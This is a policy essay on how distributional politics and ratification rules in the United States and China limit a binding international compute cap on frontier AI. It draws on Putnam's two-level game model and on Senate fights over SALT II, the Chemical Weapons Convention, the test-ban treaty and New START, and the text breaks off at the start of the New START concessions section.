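# How domestic politics in the United States and China limits international agreements on frontier AI

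## Why an agreement between governments also has to be accepted at home

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a handful of companies in the United States and China build. Many researchers, and some of the people who run those companies, think these models could do catastrophic harm. Some of them want governments to agree on limits to how far or how fast anyone may develop the next ones. A frontier AI agreement is an agreement between governments that sets such limits. The American and Chinese governments talked about AI in 2026 but have not concluded a binding limit, meaning one that a state has a legal duty to keep, unlike a declaration or a voluntary pledge.

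A diplomat who wants a binding limit on frontier AI needs support at home as well as from the other government. Under such a limit, AI companies would lose profits, firms that build data centres would lose contracts, and generals might lose a military advantage they expect. Others would gain, such as workers who fear that AI will replace them. Conflict over who gains and who loses from a policy is called distributional politics, and it can defeat an agreement that both governments want.

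### What the governments would be signing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft of such an agreement. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation whose researchers fear that superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) would lead to human extinction if companies built it with present methods. The core of the draft is a compute cap, an upper limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. Engineers measure this computing power by counting the arithmetic operations used in training, in FLOP (floating-point operations), and more operations tend to give a more capable model.

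Under the draft, states ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need advance notice and written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and either country's inspectors can refuse. Smaller runs are unrestricted. The 10²⁴ cap would forbid companies to repeat the training runs of models they had already released. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, and anyone could download both by the end of 2025.

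Enforcing a cap requires knowing where the computers are, so the parties would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and forbid any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s running continuously would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a small hidden cluster poses little threat. Better algorithms are harder to deal with, because the number of operations needed to reach a given capability has fallen roughly threefold each year. At that rate, a run at the cap two years from now would achieve what takes nine times as many operations today. Scher and colleagues therefore add a ban on research that advances general AI capabilities, and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work.

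An Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, would run the system by consensus. A technical office under the council could change the cap immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. A senator who voted for the agreement would therefore be accepting numbers that could later change, and the president's representative, not Congress, would hold the American veto.

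States will also want to know how they can leave an agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined arms control and environmental treaties, including the Washington Naval Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty once its goal was met. Mostly they have rules for a state that wants to leave early. Finke expects governments to care more about exit in AI than elsewhere, because their view of the risks and benefits is likely to change faster. He recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the cap, plus a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and a signatory that saw a non-signatory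 start building one would need time to respond. That is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

An exit clause should make an agreement easier to sign, because hesitant legislators can vote for a limit that may later end. But it also gives domestic opponents a second chance to defeat the agreement. Finke warns that developers who expect a fixed term to lapse would spend the end of it preparing to speed up development, and that the expiry date would give lobbies a deadline to organise around.

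Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up useful technology and the American lead in AI, that it would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that the political will for it did not exist when they wrote. They expect that will to appear once people, including world leaders, understand the danger. But a leader who is persuaded still needs the support of other people, some of whom may understand the danger well and have a lot to lose from an agreement.

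### Putnam's two tables

Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), the standard account of how bargaining abroad and politics at home affect each other, starts from the Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus of 1 per cent of its national product, Japan promised to aim for 7 per cent growth, and the United States promised to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. The governments carried out virtually all of these promises. In each country, a faction inside the government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but was losing the argument at home, and foreign pressure allowed it to win. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, posed as reluctant throughout and, in his advisers' phrase, "let himself be pushed".

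Putnam's two-level game model describes a leader who sits at two tables at once. Foreign leaders sit at the international table, while legislators, ministries, interest groups and the leader's own political advisers sit at the domestic one. A move that makes sense at one table may be ruinous at the other, and the leader cannot leave either. Negotiators first reach a tentative agreement at the international table, and the people at the domestic table then accept or reject it.

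Putnam calls the second stage ratification, by which he means any domestic approval an agreement needs to hold. This includes a Senate vote and the cooperation of trade unions that could wreck an austerity programme by striking. *Two-Level Games in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Heldt and Mello) extends the term to approval ratings. Domestic constituents can only accept or reject an agreement, because any amendment reopens the talks with the other side. Each constituent therefore compares the deal with having no deal, rather than with the deal they would have preferred.

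A country's win-set is all the possible agreements that would be ratified at home. An agreement can succeed only if it lies inside every party's win-set, so the win-sets must overlap, which is more likely when each is larger. The British and Argentine win-sets did not overlap before the Falklands war of 1982. Negotiators produced several tentative agreements, but domestic politics in one capital or the other blocked each of them.

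The range of agreements that a country would accept at home, called its win-set, depends partly on what people think will happen without an agreement. Those who expect to do well without one are hard to satisfy. An investor who believes that American companies are about to win the AI race sees little harm in having no limits, while someone who expects a disaster sees enormous harm. The two would vote differently on the same draft even if they agreed about every clause.

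Internal division does not necessarily prevent an agreement, and it can give a negotiator more options. Putnam gives an example with two possible deals, A and B. Suppose 45 per cent of constituents would accept only A, another 45 per cent would accept only B, and the remaining 10 per cent prefer B but would take either. Each deal then has 55 per cent support over no deal, so the negotiator has two options. If instead 90 per cent would accept only A, the country is more united but the negotiator has only one option.

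#### Promises that a leader cannot keep

A state can break an agreement because its leaders decide to cheat or because they cannot deliver what they promised. Putnam calls the second case involuntary defection. During the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a customs rule that other countries disliked, but Congress refused. Fear of involuntary defection can do as much damage as the defection itself. In the mid-1980s, German officials held back from economic coordination partly because they doubted that Ronald Reagan could deliver a promised cut in the budget deficit, however sincerely he meant it.

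Cheating and a lack of domestic support also need different remedies. Inspectors at data centres might deter cheating by catching a secret training run, but they cannot make Congress fund their work.

#### Buying votes

A leader can widen a win-set with side payments, which are benefits given to a domestic group or legislator in return for accepting the agreement. During the fight over the Panama Canal Treaty, Jimmy Carter's White House offered wavering senators public works projects and other benefits. Putnam advises valuing such a payment only by the votes it adds, so a small favour to an undecided senator is worth more than a large one to a senator who has already decided.

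Compensation, such as retraining or wage insurance, is a kind of side payment to people harmed by an agreement or a technology. It can both make up for their losses and win votes for ratification, but these purposes can conflict. The people who lose most may live in states whose senators' votes are already decided, and by Putnam's reasoning money spent on them is wasted. A government that spends to win votes will therefore undercompensate many of the people harmed, but if it spends according to losses, it may run out of money before it wins over 67 senators.

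Leaders also have interests of their own, so a deal that would win ratification still fails if the negotiator dislikes it or would have to rebuild a political coalition to pass it. Putnam's example is the Versailles Treaty. In 1919, perhaps 80 per cent of the Senate and public would have accepted the treaty with reservations that Britain and France could accept, but Woodrow Wilson refused the reservations.

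#### The strength of weak negotiators

Narrow win-sets make agreement less likely, but they also help a negotiator get better terms. A leader who can truthfully say that the legislature would never pass a demand has a good reason to refuse it. This idea is called the Schelling conjecture, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who proposed it in 1960. American officials used this tactic with Panama, warning its government several times that the new canal treaty would have to satisfy 67 senators. But if both sides narrow their win-sets to look tough, the win-sets may no longer overlap.

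### How well the model has held up

Political scientists have tested Putnam's account for more than three decades, with mixed results. *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (Evans, Jacobson and Putnam, 1993) collected eleven case studies, from the nuclear missile talks of the 1980s to loans from the International Monetary Fund. Hug and König (2002), in *In View of Ratification*, judged that those cases gave hardly any general support to the simple hypothesis about win-sets. They also cited formal work by Thomas Hammond and Brandon Prins, who concluded that "anything is possible". In that work, a domestic constraint may help or hurt a negotiator, depending on who wants what.

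Hug and König tested whether domestic constraints shaped the European Union's Amsterdam Treaty, which all fifteen member states had to ratify under their own rules. Officials had prepared a maximal draft, and governments then struck out about half of its issues. Hug and König identified the party whose votes were decisive in each parliament and concluded that these domestic constraints, combined with the governments' own preferences, explain the final treaty better than those preferences alone. Governments facing such constraints drop clauses during negotiation, so no ratification vote fails. In a frontier AI agreement, the first clauses dropped might well be those on foreign inspectors or the research ban.

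The Schelling conjecture has faced more criticism. Humphreys points out in *Strategic Ratification* that a small win-set can rule out good outcomes as well as bad ones, so there is no obvious reason why it should help on balance. But his own model supports the conjecture in a wide class of cases. In the model, a ratifier can turn down an acceptable offer in the hope of a better one, and the negotiator gains from having a ratifier whenever everyone loses from delay, except where negotiators are very impatient and the stakes are hard to divide. Trade talks provide some support too, as Meunier, in an article on bargaining between the European Union and the United States, attributes the EU's frequent successes to institutions that constrain its negotiators.

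Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, studied negotiations in which both sides face constraints at home. If each side knows how tightly the other is constrained, the more constrained side does better. If they don't know, they may delay, and both may end up worse off than if neither had been constrained. The second case seems closer to that of the United States and China, since Putnam noted that even the allies negotiating at Bonn usually misjudged one another's domestic politics.

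Other work questions how fixed these domestic constraints are. Survey experiments in *The Power of Compromise* (2020) suggest that leaders lose less public approval than commonly thought when they propose a compromise themselves. If so, public opinion constrains leaders less than Putnam implied. Elections, however, can still get in the way of agreements. In the model of *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023), a hawkish leader can reopen a deal after an election more effectively than a dovish one, because a hawk's threat to walk away is believable. Voters who anticipate this can lead hawks to reject deals before the election that would benefit both countries. Milne (2011), in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, used archives from the Vietnam talks to challenge Putnam's account of negotiators' aims.

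*Untied Hands* (Reiter, 2025) also casts doubt on whether states tie their own hands on purpose. It argues that governments that threaten war avoid doing this because they prefer to stay free to back down. The argument is about war, however, and presidents inherit a legislature's veto over treaties rather than choosing it. Still, Finke expects governments that sign an AI agreement to want the same kind of flexibility.

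The claims that survive these criticisms are fairly modest. The overlap condition is nearly true by definition, and involuntary defection clearly happens. Predictions about who gets the better bargain depend on details that outsiders rarely know.

### The American routes to approval

In the United States, the size of the win-set depends heavily on which legal form the president chooses for the agreement. There are four main forms, and Congress can use a special procedure to speed up approval of one of them.

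| Form | Who must approve | What can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of the senators present | In practice, the president, under the treaty's withdrawal clause |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Majorities of both houses; in practice 60 senators, to end debate | Withdrawal, though lawyers dispute the president's power to do it alone; the implementing law stands until Congress repeals it |
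| The same agreement under fast-track | Simple majorities of both houses, with a deadline and no amendments | The same |
| Executive agreement | The president alone | Any later president |
| Political commitment | The president alone | Any president, at any time, without breaking the law |

Treaties are the hardest route. If all hundred senators vote, 34 can block a treaty, and Carter complained in his memoirs that many treaties never come up for consideration as a result. A congressional-executive agreement needs fewer Senate votes but also requires approval by the House of Representatives. Presidents use these agreements mainly for trade, but Congress set a precedent in arms control when it approved the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on offensive missiles this way.

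The embarrassing American Selling Price affair led Congress to create fast-track in the Trade Act of 1974, which guaranteed that it would vote on trade agreements without amending them. Putnam observes that in return Congress asked for an elaborate system of private-sector committees, which brought industry close to the talks and made business groups face the consequences of their own demands. The most recent grant of fast-track passed in 2015 after a bitter fight over aid to displaced workers, covered only trade, and expired in 2021. A president who wanted to use the procedure for an AI agreement would first have to get it from Congress, and opponents would treat that vote as the vote on the agreement itself.

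A president can act faster without Congress, but the resulting agreement is weaker. An executive agreement, such as the 1981 accords that freed the American hostages in Iran, binds the country under international law. But a president cannot use one to spend money that Congress has not approved or to override a statute. A 1961 law also requires a treaty or further legislation before the United States accepts limits on its armaments "in a militarily significant manner". Whether that law covers a cap on training AI models is unsettled, and if it does, a president might not be able to agree to a cap alone. A president can also make a political commitment, but it is not legally binding. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a commitment of this kind, and Donald Trump withdrew from it in 2018.

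A treaty does not guarantee that the United States will stay in an agreement. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 on six months' notice, with no vote in Congress. The Constitution sets out how the United States enters a treaty but not how it leaves one. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, though no court has yet tested this rule. Congress could attach a similar condition to a frontier AI agreement.

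Even a treaty would probably not by itself give inspectors access to private data centres. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law that implemented it, including inspections of American plants, until October 1998. Whether an AI agreement is a treaty or takes another form, the House is therefore likely to have a say, and both houses will have to keep funding it. The form determines how hard the agreement is to approve, but how long it lasts depends more on how many members of Congress still want it five years later.

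### Who ratifies in a one-party state

Ratification need not be democratic. Putnam's example is Japan in 1930, where the prevailing interpretation of the constitution gave the military a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty. In *The Six-Party Talks*, a study of the negotiations over North Korea's nuclear programme, Roesch finds Putnam's treatment of ratification underdeveloped and proposes as a general rule that every government acts on behalf of some people or groups at home, who vary from place to place and over time.

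China's constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress the power to ratify treaties and important agreements. In practice, the committee approves what the top leaders of the Chinese Communist Party, above all Xi Jinping, have already decided. To cap AI training, those leaders would still need the cooperation of the armed forces and security services, the ministries that direct industrial policy, and provincial officials who have staked local budgets on AI. The public has no vote, but the party bases much of its claim to rule on growth, jobs and national strength. Scholars call this performance legitimacy, and it gives the party reason to fear a deal that looks like surrender.

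China's leaders can deliver on a promise more reliably than an American president can, so involuntary defection is less of a worry. For the same reason, their bargaining position is weaker, at least in theory. Putnam remarks that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship cannot credibly claim that domestic pressure rules out a deal. An agreement with China may also not last, because its leaders can both enter and abandon one without an outside vote, and foreigners would see little of the internal debate beforehand.

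### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Negotiators can set a compute cap anywhere from 0 (no restriction) to 10 (a complete halt). China accepts anything from 4 to 7, because a cap below 4 would leave the American lead untouched and one above 7 would hurt Chinese industry too much. In the US Senate, where all hundred senators vote, support shrinks as the cap tightens and falls below half above 5. A compensation package for workers and regions that lose from the cap would add five votes at every level.

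| Strictness of the cap | Senate votes | Votes with compensation | China accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75 | 80 | No |
| 3 | 70 | 75 | No |
| 4 | 64 | 69 | Yes |
| 5 | 55 | 60 | Yes |

As a treaty, the agreement needs 67 votes in the Senate. The American win-set, the range of caps that could be ratified at home, stops at 3, and the Chinese one starts at 4. There is therefore no deal, even though 64 senators would vote for a cap that China would also accept. If a president signed at 4 anyway, it would probably lead to involuntary defection, where a government fails to keep an agreement because it cannot get it ratified.

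With the compensation package, support at 4 rises from 64 to 69. This makes a treaty possible there, though it would fail if three senators changed their minds. The five extra votes at 2 and 3 don't affect the outcome, which is Putnam's point about marginal votes. At 5 the total is 60, which is still too few, so if Chinese negotiators press for a cap of 5, the Americans can truthfully say that the Senate would reject it.

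The other option is to change the agreement's legal form. If the House agrees, a cap of 4 can pass as an ordinary congressional-executive agreement without any compensation, because 64 senators are enough to end debate. A cap of 5 has only 55 supporters, too few to overcome a filibuster, but it can pass under fast-track, which requires a simple majority. The range of possible deals has then grown from one level to two, and the Americans have lost their excuse for refusing the stricter one.

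An agreement that passes the Senate narrowly is easier to undo. If a cap passed 55 to 45 and opponents then replaced six of its supporters, only 49 senators would still support it. That could endanger the money for inspectors, which the Senate must approve every year, and a president who wanted to withdraw would have a majority of the Senate on his side.

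## Arms control treaties in the US Senate

No president has yet asked the Senate to approve a limit on AI, but presidents have often asked it to approve limits on weapons. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) lists fifteen major arms control agreements that the United States has signed with Moscow since 1945, some of which included other countries. Congress approved thirteen, the Senate rejected one, and one never came to a vote. Presidents sometimes had to make large concessions to win approval.

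### SALT II, which never came to a vote

Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear missiles and bombers, in June 1979. Many senators already thought Carter soft on defence. He had cancelled the B-1 bomber, agreed to hand over the Panama Canal, and spoken in his inaugural address of eliminating all nuclear weapons. After the 1978 midterms Madeleine Albright, then a White House aide, calculated that to get the treaty ratified, the administration had to keep every vote it had and win over 20 of the 24 undecided senators.

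The White House looked for a senator whom undecided colleagues would follow on defence. Henry Jackson, a Democrat and a fierce critic of the Soviet Union, compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, the Republican leader, wanted to run for president and came out against it. That left Sam Nunn, a conservative Democrat from Georgia with a reputation for military expertise. Nunn offered his support if defence spending grew by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, rather than the 3 per cent Carter had asked for.

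Carter resisted for months because Nunn wanted more military spending than the Pentagon had requested. Agreeing to it also risked losing votes on the other side, since three anti-nuclear senators had warned Carter against building up weapons that the treaty did not cover. On 12 December 1979 Carter announced an increase of about 4 per cent, which did not fully satisfy Nunn. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan two weeks later, and in January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside.

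Dan Caldwell, a historian of SALT II whose work Kreps and colleagues rely on, believes the Senate would have approved the treaty had it voted in August 1979. He may be too confident, because the Foreign Relations Committee endorsed it that November by only 9 votes to 6, or 60 per cent, short of the two thirds a treaty needs in the full Senate. But Carter was close enough to winning approval that the concessions one senator wanted in return for support mattered.

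### Why doves pay more

Hawks put more weight on military strength than doves do. According to the old saying that only Nixon could go to China, only a hawk can make peace with an enemy without looking weak. Kreps and colleagues think that a dove can do it too, but must make larger concessions to win approval at home. They call the extra concessions the ratification premium.

Their explanation starts from what senators can learn from a president's signature. Most senators cannot judge whether an adversary will keep its promises, while the president, who sees the intelligence, has a better idea. In the formal model each politician's payoff is

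U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

Here m is the share of its resources that the United States spends on its military, f is the adversary's share, and g is the weight the politician gives to power abroad compared with consumption at home. Hawks have a higher g than doves.

In this invented example, each country spends 0.25, and a treaty would cut both to 0.16. If the adversary cheats, it keeps spending 0.25.

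| | No treaty | Treaty, both sides cut | Treaty, adversary cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkish president (g = 1.44) | 1.47 | 1.56 | 1.40 |
| Senator with the deciding vote (g = 1) | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.23 |
| Dovish president (g = 0.64) | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

A senator who wants an arms control treaty only if the adversary will comply can infer from a hawkish president's signature that the president expects compliance, because he wants the treaty on the same condition. A dovish president wanted to spend less on the military anyway and gains from the treaty even if the adversary cheats, so the senator can't infer the same from his signature.

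A hawkish senator who understands the subject can supply the missing reassurance by endorsing the treaty, but he may want something in return. Suppose he has the same payoffs as the hawkish president but belongs to the opposing party, and denying the president a victory is worth 0.12 to him. If the adversary will comply, the treaty is worth 0.09 to him, so a concession worth 0.03 is enough to get his endorsement. If the adversary will cheat, the treaty is worth −0.07 to him, so he needs a concession worth 0.19. Other senators can see what the president conceded. An endorsement given for a small concession therefore reassures them, even though everyone knows about the exchange.

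The concessions that presidents make to win senators' support for an arms treaty are usually military spending that the treaty does not limit. A senator who endorsed the treaty in return for a new bridge would lose the credibility that made his endorsement valuable. Dovish presidents may therefore cut one kind of weapon and spend more on others, so total military effort falls by less than the treaty suggests.

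Kreps and colleagues tested this on two pairs of similar agreements, each with one Republican and one Democratic president. Nixon's SALT I agreements of 1972 passed the Senate 88 to 2. He promised the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, money for the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber, but his adviser Henry Kissinger later wrote that the administration was "determined to do anyway" what it had promised. For SALT II, Carter had to offer more than the Joint Chiefs wanted. George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia had almost no verification rules of its own, and the Senate approved it unanimously in March 2003. Barack Obama had to offer a very expensive spending package for New START, which made similar cuts and had stricter verification.

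Two pairs of cases are too few to settle the matter, and party voting might explain much of the pattern. In every vote that Kreps and colleagues tabulate, at least 83 per cent of Democrats supported the agreement, whoever was president. A Republican president can therefore add his own party's votes to most of the Democrats', while a Democratic president has to find the remaining votes among Republicans. The Democrat would have to offer more to win ratification even if every senator knew what the Russians intended. Kreps and colleagues concede something close to this, since in their model hawkishness and a partisan wish to see the president fail produce identical behaviour.

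*In the Shadow of Elections* presents a model in which hawks' stronger bargaining position in later talks can, in extreme cases, lead them to accept worse deals than doves would.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997

Most nuclear treaties bind governments, which own the weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention also affects private companies, which makes it the closest precedent for a frontier AI agreement. It bans developing, producing, stockpiling and using chemical weapons, and it allows international inspectors to visit factories that make pesticides or medicines because they use some of the same ingredients.

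Ronald Reagan's administration proposed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1984, George H. W. Bush signed it in January 1993, and Bill Clinton had to get it through the Senate. In 1996 the Foreign Relations Committee recommended approval with seven conditions (*Senate Executive Report 104-33*), but Clinton's allies withdrew the treaty from the floor that September because they lacked the votes. The Senate approved it on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions (Clinton 1997, *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*). All 45 Democrats and 29 of the Republicans voted for it.

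#### What Jesse Helms won

The committee's chairman, Jesse Helms of North Carolina, opposed the convention and could keep it from reaching the floor. On 29 January 1997 he wrote to the majority leader, Trent Lott, that Republican priorities should come first (The Spokesman-Review, *Helms Plans To Use Chemical-Arms Ban As Bargaining Chip*, 1997). These included reorganising the State Department and reforming the United Nations, neither of which concerned chemical weapons.

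On 18 April, six days before the vote, Clinton announced that he would fold two independent agencies into the State Department: the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which negotiated treaties like this one, and the United States Information Agency, which ran American broadcasting and cultural programmes abroad. Congress enacted the merger in October 1998, in the same spending act that contained the rules for chemical inspections. The UN reforms came a year later, when Helms and the committee's senior Democrat, Joe Biden, tied payment of overdue American contributions to changes in how the organisation was run.

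Helms still voted against the convention, so Clinton's concessions to him secured only the chance to hold a vote. In the ratification premium, by contrast, a president makes concessions to a respected hawk in return for an endorsement of the treaty. A committee chairman can demand concessions just for letting a treaty come to a vote, and they need not have any connection with its subject.

The 28 conditions were another concession, and *U.S. Senate's Conditions to Ratification of the CWC* (1997) made them binding on the president. One forbade taking samples out of the United States for analysis in a foreign laboratory. Another required inspectors to have a search warrant if a company refused to let them in. The 1998 law also let the president refuse an inspection that he thought might threaten national security. Supporters defeated five further conditions on the floor, including one that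 would have delayed American membership until countries such as Iran and Libya had joined, which could have let hostile governments keep the United States out indefinitely.

#### Why the chemical companies wanted inspectors

American chemical companies once lobbied against restraints on chemical weapons, but by the 1990s their trade association was among the most active supporters of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing record, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), shows why. Fred Webber, president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, told the senators that his members did not make chemical weapons, so the ban took no product away from them. It would also force foreign countries to adopt export controls that American companies already had to obey.

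The convention also imposed its burdens narrowly. It sorts chemicals by how close they are to being weapons and how widely industry uses them. Biden told the committee how the convention was expected to affect the United States.

| Type of chemical | Who is covered | Number in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and ingredients with little commercial use | Producers and users | 11 facilities |
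| Schedule 2: direct ingredients with limited commercial use | Producers and users, mostly above 1 ton | Fewer than 35 facilities |
| Schedule 3: indirect ingredients with wide commercial use | Producers, importers and exporters above 30 tons | About 100 facilities |
| Other organic chemicals | Producers above 200 tons, or 30 tons for some types | Up to 1,800 companies |

Most of the 1,800 companies in the last group had to fill in only a short form. Oil refineries, breweries and makers of plastics and explosives were exempt altogether. By Webber's count, only about 200 facilities had to both report and accept inspections, and most of them belonged to members of his association.

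Staying outside the convention would have hurt the industry more than joining. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined, a rule that American negotiators had demanded. According to the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Industry strongly supports CWC*, the association estimated that these restrictions could put $600 million of sales a year at risk. That was only about 1 per cent of the industry's $60 billion in annual exports, but the costs of joining were small too, and companies that supported the treaty could also improve the industry's poor public image.

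Timing also mattered, because enough other countries had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention for it to take effect on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. In Putnam's terms, having no agreement was no longer an option for American companies, which could only choose between being inside or outside one. A frontier AI agreement between the United States and China could not put American companies in this position, because it would not exist without the United States.

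#### The confidentiality terms

Webber testified that protecting confidential business information had been the industry's "top priority". Industry representatives helped write the inspection rules over many years and tried them out. The Bureau of Export Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that would deal with companies, also tested the reporting forms with the industry.

A plant due for regular inspections could negotiate a facility agreement setting out in advance what inspectors may see and how. For a surprise inspection requested by another country, the convention provides for managed access, under which American officials negotiate with the inspectors over which places and records they can examine. Government officials accompany the inspectors throughout. The convention also has an annex on how inspectors must handle secrets.

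Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical in Houston worried that a competitor could copy his processes just by learning how he arranged his production line or what temperatures he used. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department answered that plants like his would face no inspections for at least three years. After that, the company could tell the government which rooms and procedures it wanted to hide, and the agreement would exclude them. Biden added that inspectors would make only about 20 visits a year to this whole class of plant. Inspectors needed to know only that a plant was not making weapons, not how it made its products.

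The industry was not unanimous. A witness against the treaty brought a letter from the president of Sterling Chemicals, while another Sterling executive had signed the association's letter in favour. Helms said that the association represented 191 of at least 3,000 companies that the treaty would affect. He quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, who argued that large firms' ability to cope well with regulation keeps smaller competitors out. The treaty's supporters had better evidence on small business, though. *Business backs the CWC* recorded that the National Federation of Independent Business, which represents small firms, said its members would not be affected.

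Other opponents questioned the industry's motives. *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, suggested that chemical companies hoped to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. It offered little evidence for this, and Webber pointed to his industry's long support for strict export controls. The same paper conceded that chemical companies faced tighter export limits if the United States stayed out, which was reason enough for them to support the treaty.

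#### How far the precedent applies to AI

Like the chemical convention, the draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues sets thresholds by quantity, exempts small users and sends inspectors to private sites. Managed access could let inspectors check how many chips a data centre has, and how it uses them, without seeing everything else there.

But the Chemical Weapons Convention did not require companies to give up anything they wanted to sell. A cap on AI training would stop a company from making its next and probably most valuable product, as if the convention had banned new plastics. AI developers may also find it harder to protect their secrets from inspectors, because an inspector enforcing a ban on certain research would need to know what research the company was doing.

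Drug companies may be a better comparison. In 2000 governments were negotiating inspections for the treaty against biological weapons, which had none. The General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for Congress, reported that the pharmaceutical industry was worried about its trade secrets, its reputation and the cost. The George W. Bush administration rejected the draft inspection rules in 2001, partly because of the risk to confidential business information. Officials also doubted that inspections would catch cheaters. No company lobby pressed for the rules the way chemical makers had pressed for theirs.

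### The test-ban vote, 1999

Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, in 1996. On 13 October 1999 the Senate voted against it, 51 to 48. This was the first time it had rejected a multilateral security agreement since the Treaty of Versailles, according to the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group that supported the ban. Only four Republicans voted in favour.

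In 1995 Clinton promised the nuclear weapons laboratories a programme, costing about $4.5 billion a year, to check the condition of American warheads without exploding any. The laboratories' directors then accepted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The Senate would decide the treaty's fate, but no Republican hawk with influence over his colleagues there had negotiated the programme or owed Clinton anything for it.

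Helms had refused to consider the treaty until Clinton submitted the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and changes to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Helms expected to defeat both, so Clinton could not sensibly agree. For two years the committee held no hearing devoted to the test ban. On 20 July 1999 all 45 Democrats wrote to Lott to demand hearings, and Senator Byron Dorgan and several pressure groups then led a campaign by the treaty's supporters. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, Lott and Helms then abruptly scheduled a vote.

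Democrats had agreed to a vote they could not win. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Right Thing for Our Country*, Helms, Lott, Jon Kyl of Arizona and Paul Coverdell of Georgia had quietly counted votes beforehand. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, briefed Republican senators over lunch on 21 September and then in small groups. He spent thirty minutes alone with Susan Collins, a wavering moderate from Maine, and helped to persuade her to vote against. By the end of the month 44 Republicans had promised to vote no, ten more than opponents needed. The ratification premium depends heavily on the judgement of experts like Schlesinger, but he opposed the treaty.

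Supporters then tried to avoid the vote. International Information Programs' *Senate Moves Toward Rejection of Treaty* (1999) reported that party leaders discussed postponing the treaty until 2001, after Clinton had left office. John Warner, a Republican who opposed the treaty, also wanted a delay because he feared the message that rejection would send abroad. The talks failed on the day of the vote. Clinton promised that the United States would keep observing its moratorium on testing, but any later president could drop that policy.

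Opponents of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty doubted that scientists could guarantee the reliability of warheads without testing them, or that monitors could detect very small explosions. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Should Reject Ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* later repeated another complaint, that the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, so other countries might interpret the ban more loosely than the United States.

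Supporters thought politics had mattered more. Kimball (2009), in *Learning from the 1999 Vote on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, blamed miscalculation by the treaty's backers, senators who had not studied the issues, and partisan division. The Los Angeles Times commentary *Impeachment Drama Act III* gave as much weight to distrust between Clinton and the Senate, which had tried him earlier that year after his impeachment. John Isaacs, an arms control lobbyist, said in the Arms Control Association's *Damage Assessment* that Lott had handled the treaty like a domestic issue such as gun control. Kimball and Isaacs had lost the fight, so they would naturally blame politics rather than the treaty. But the two explanations could both be true, because a senator who distrusted Clinton had more reason to take the technical doubts seriously.

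### New START, 2010

New START limits the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Obama signed it in April 2010, and the Senate approved it on 22 December by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favor. It received only four more votes than the 67 it would have needed if all 100 senators had voted.

Republicans set their conditions for supporting the treaty before it was signed. In December 2009 all 40 Republican senators and one independent wrote to Obama demanding modernisation of nuclear weapons and of the laboratories and factories that maintain them, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Obama Bails Out Arms Reduction Treaty by Dramatically Increasing Nuclear Weapons Budgets*. Kyl, by then the second-ranking Republican, negotiated for the party and had at least thirty contacts with the administration between August 2009 and November 2010.

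#### How much Obama promised

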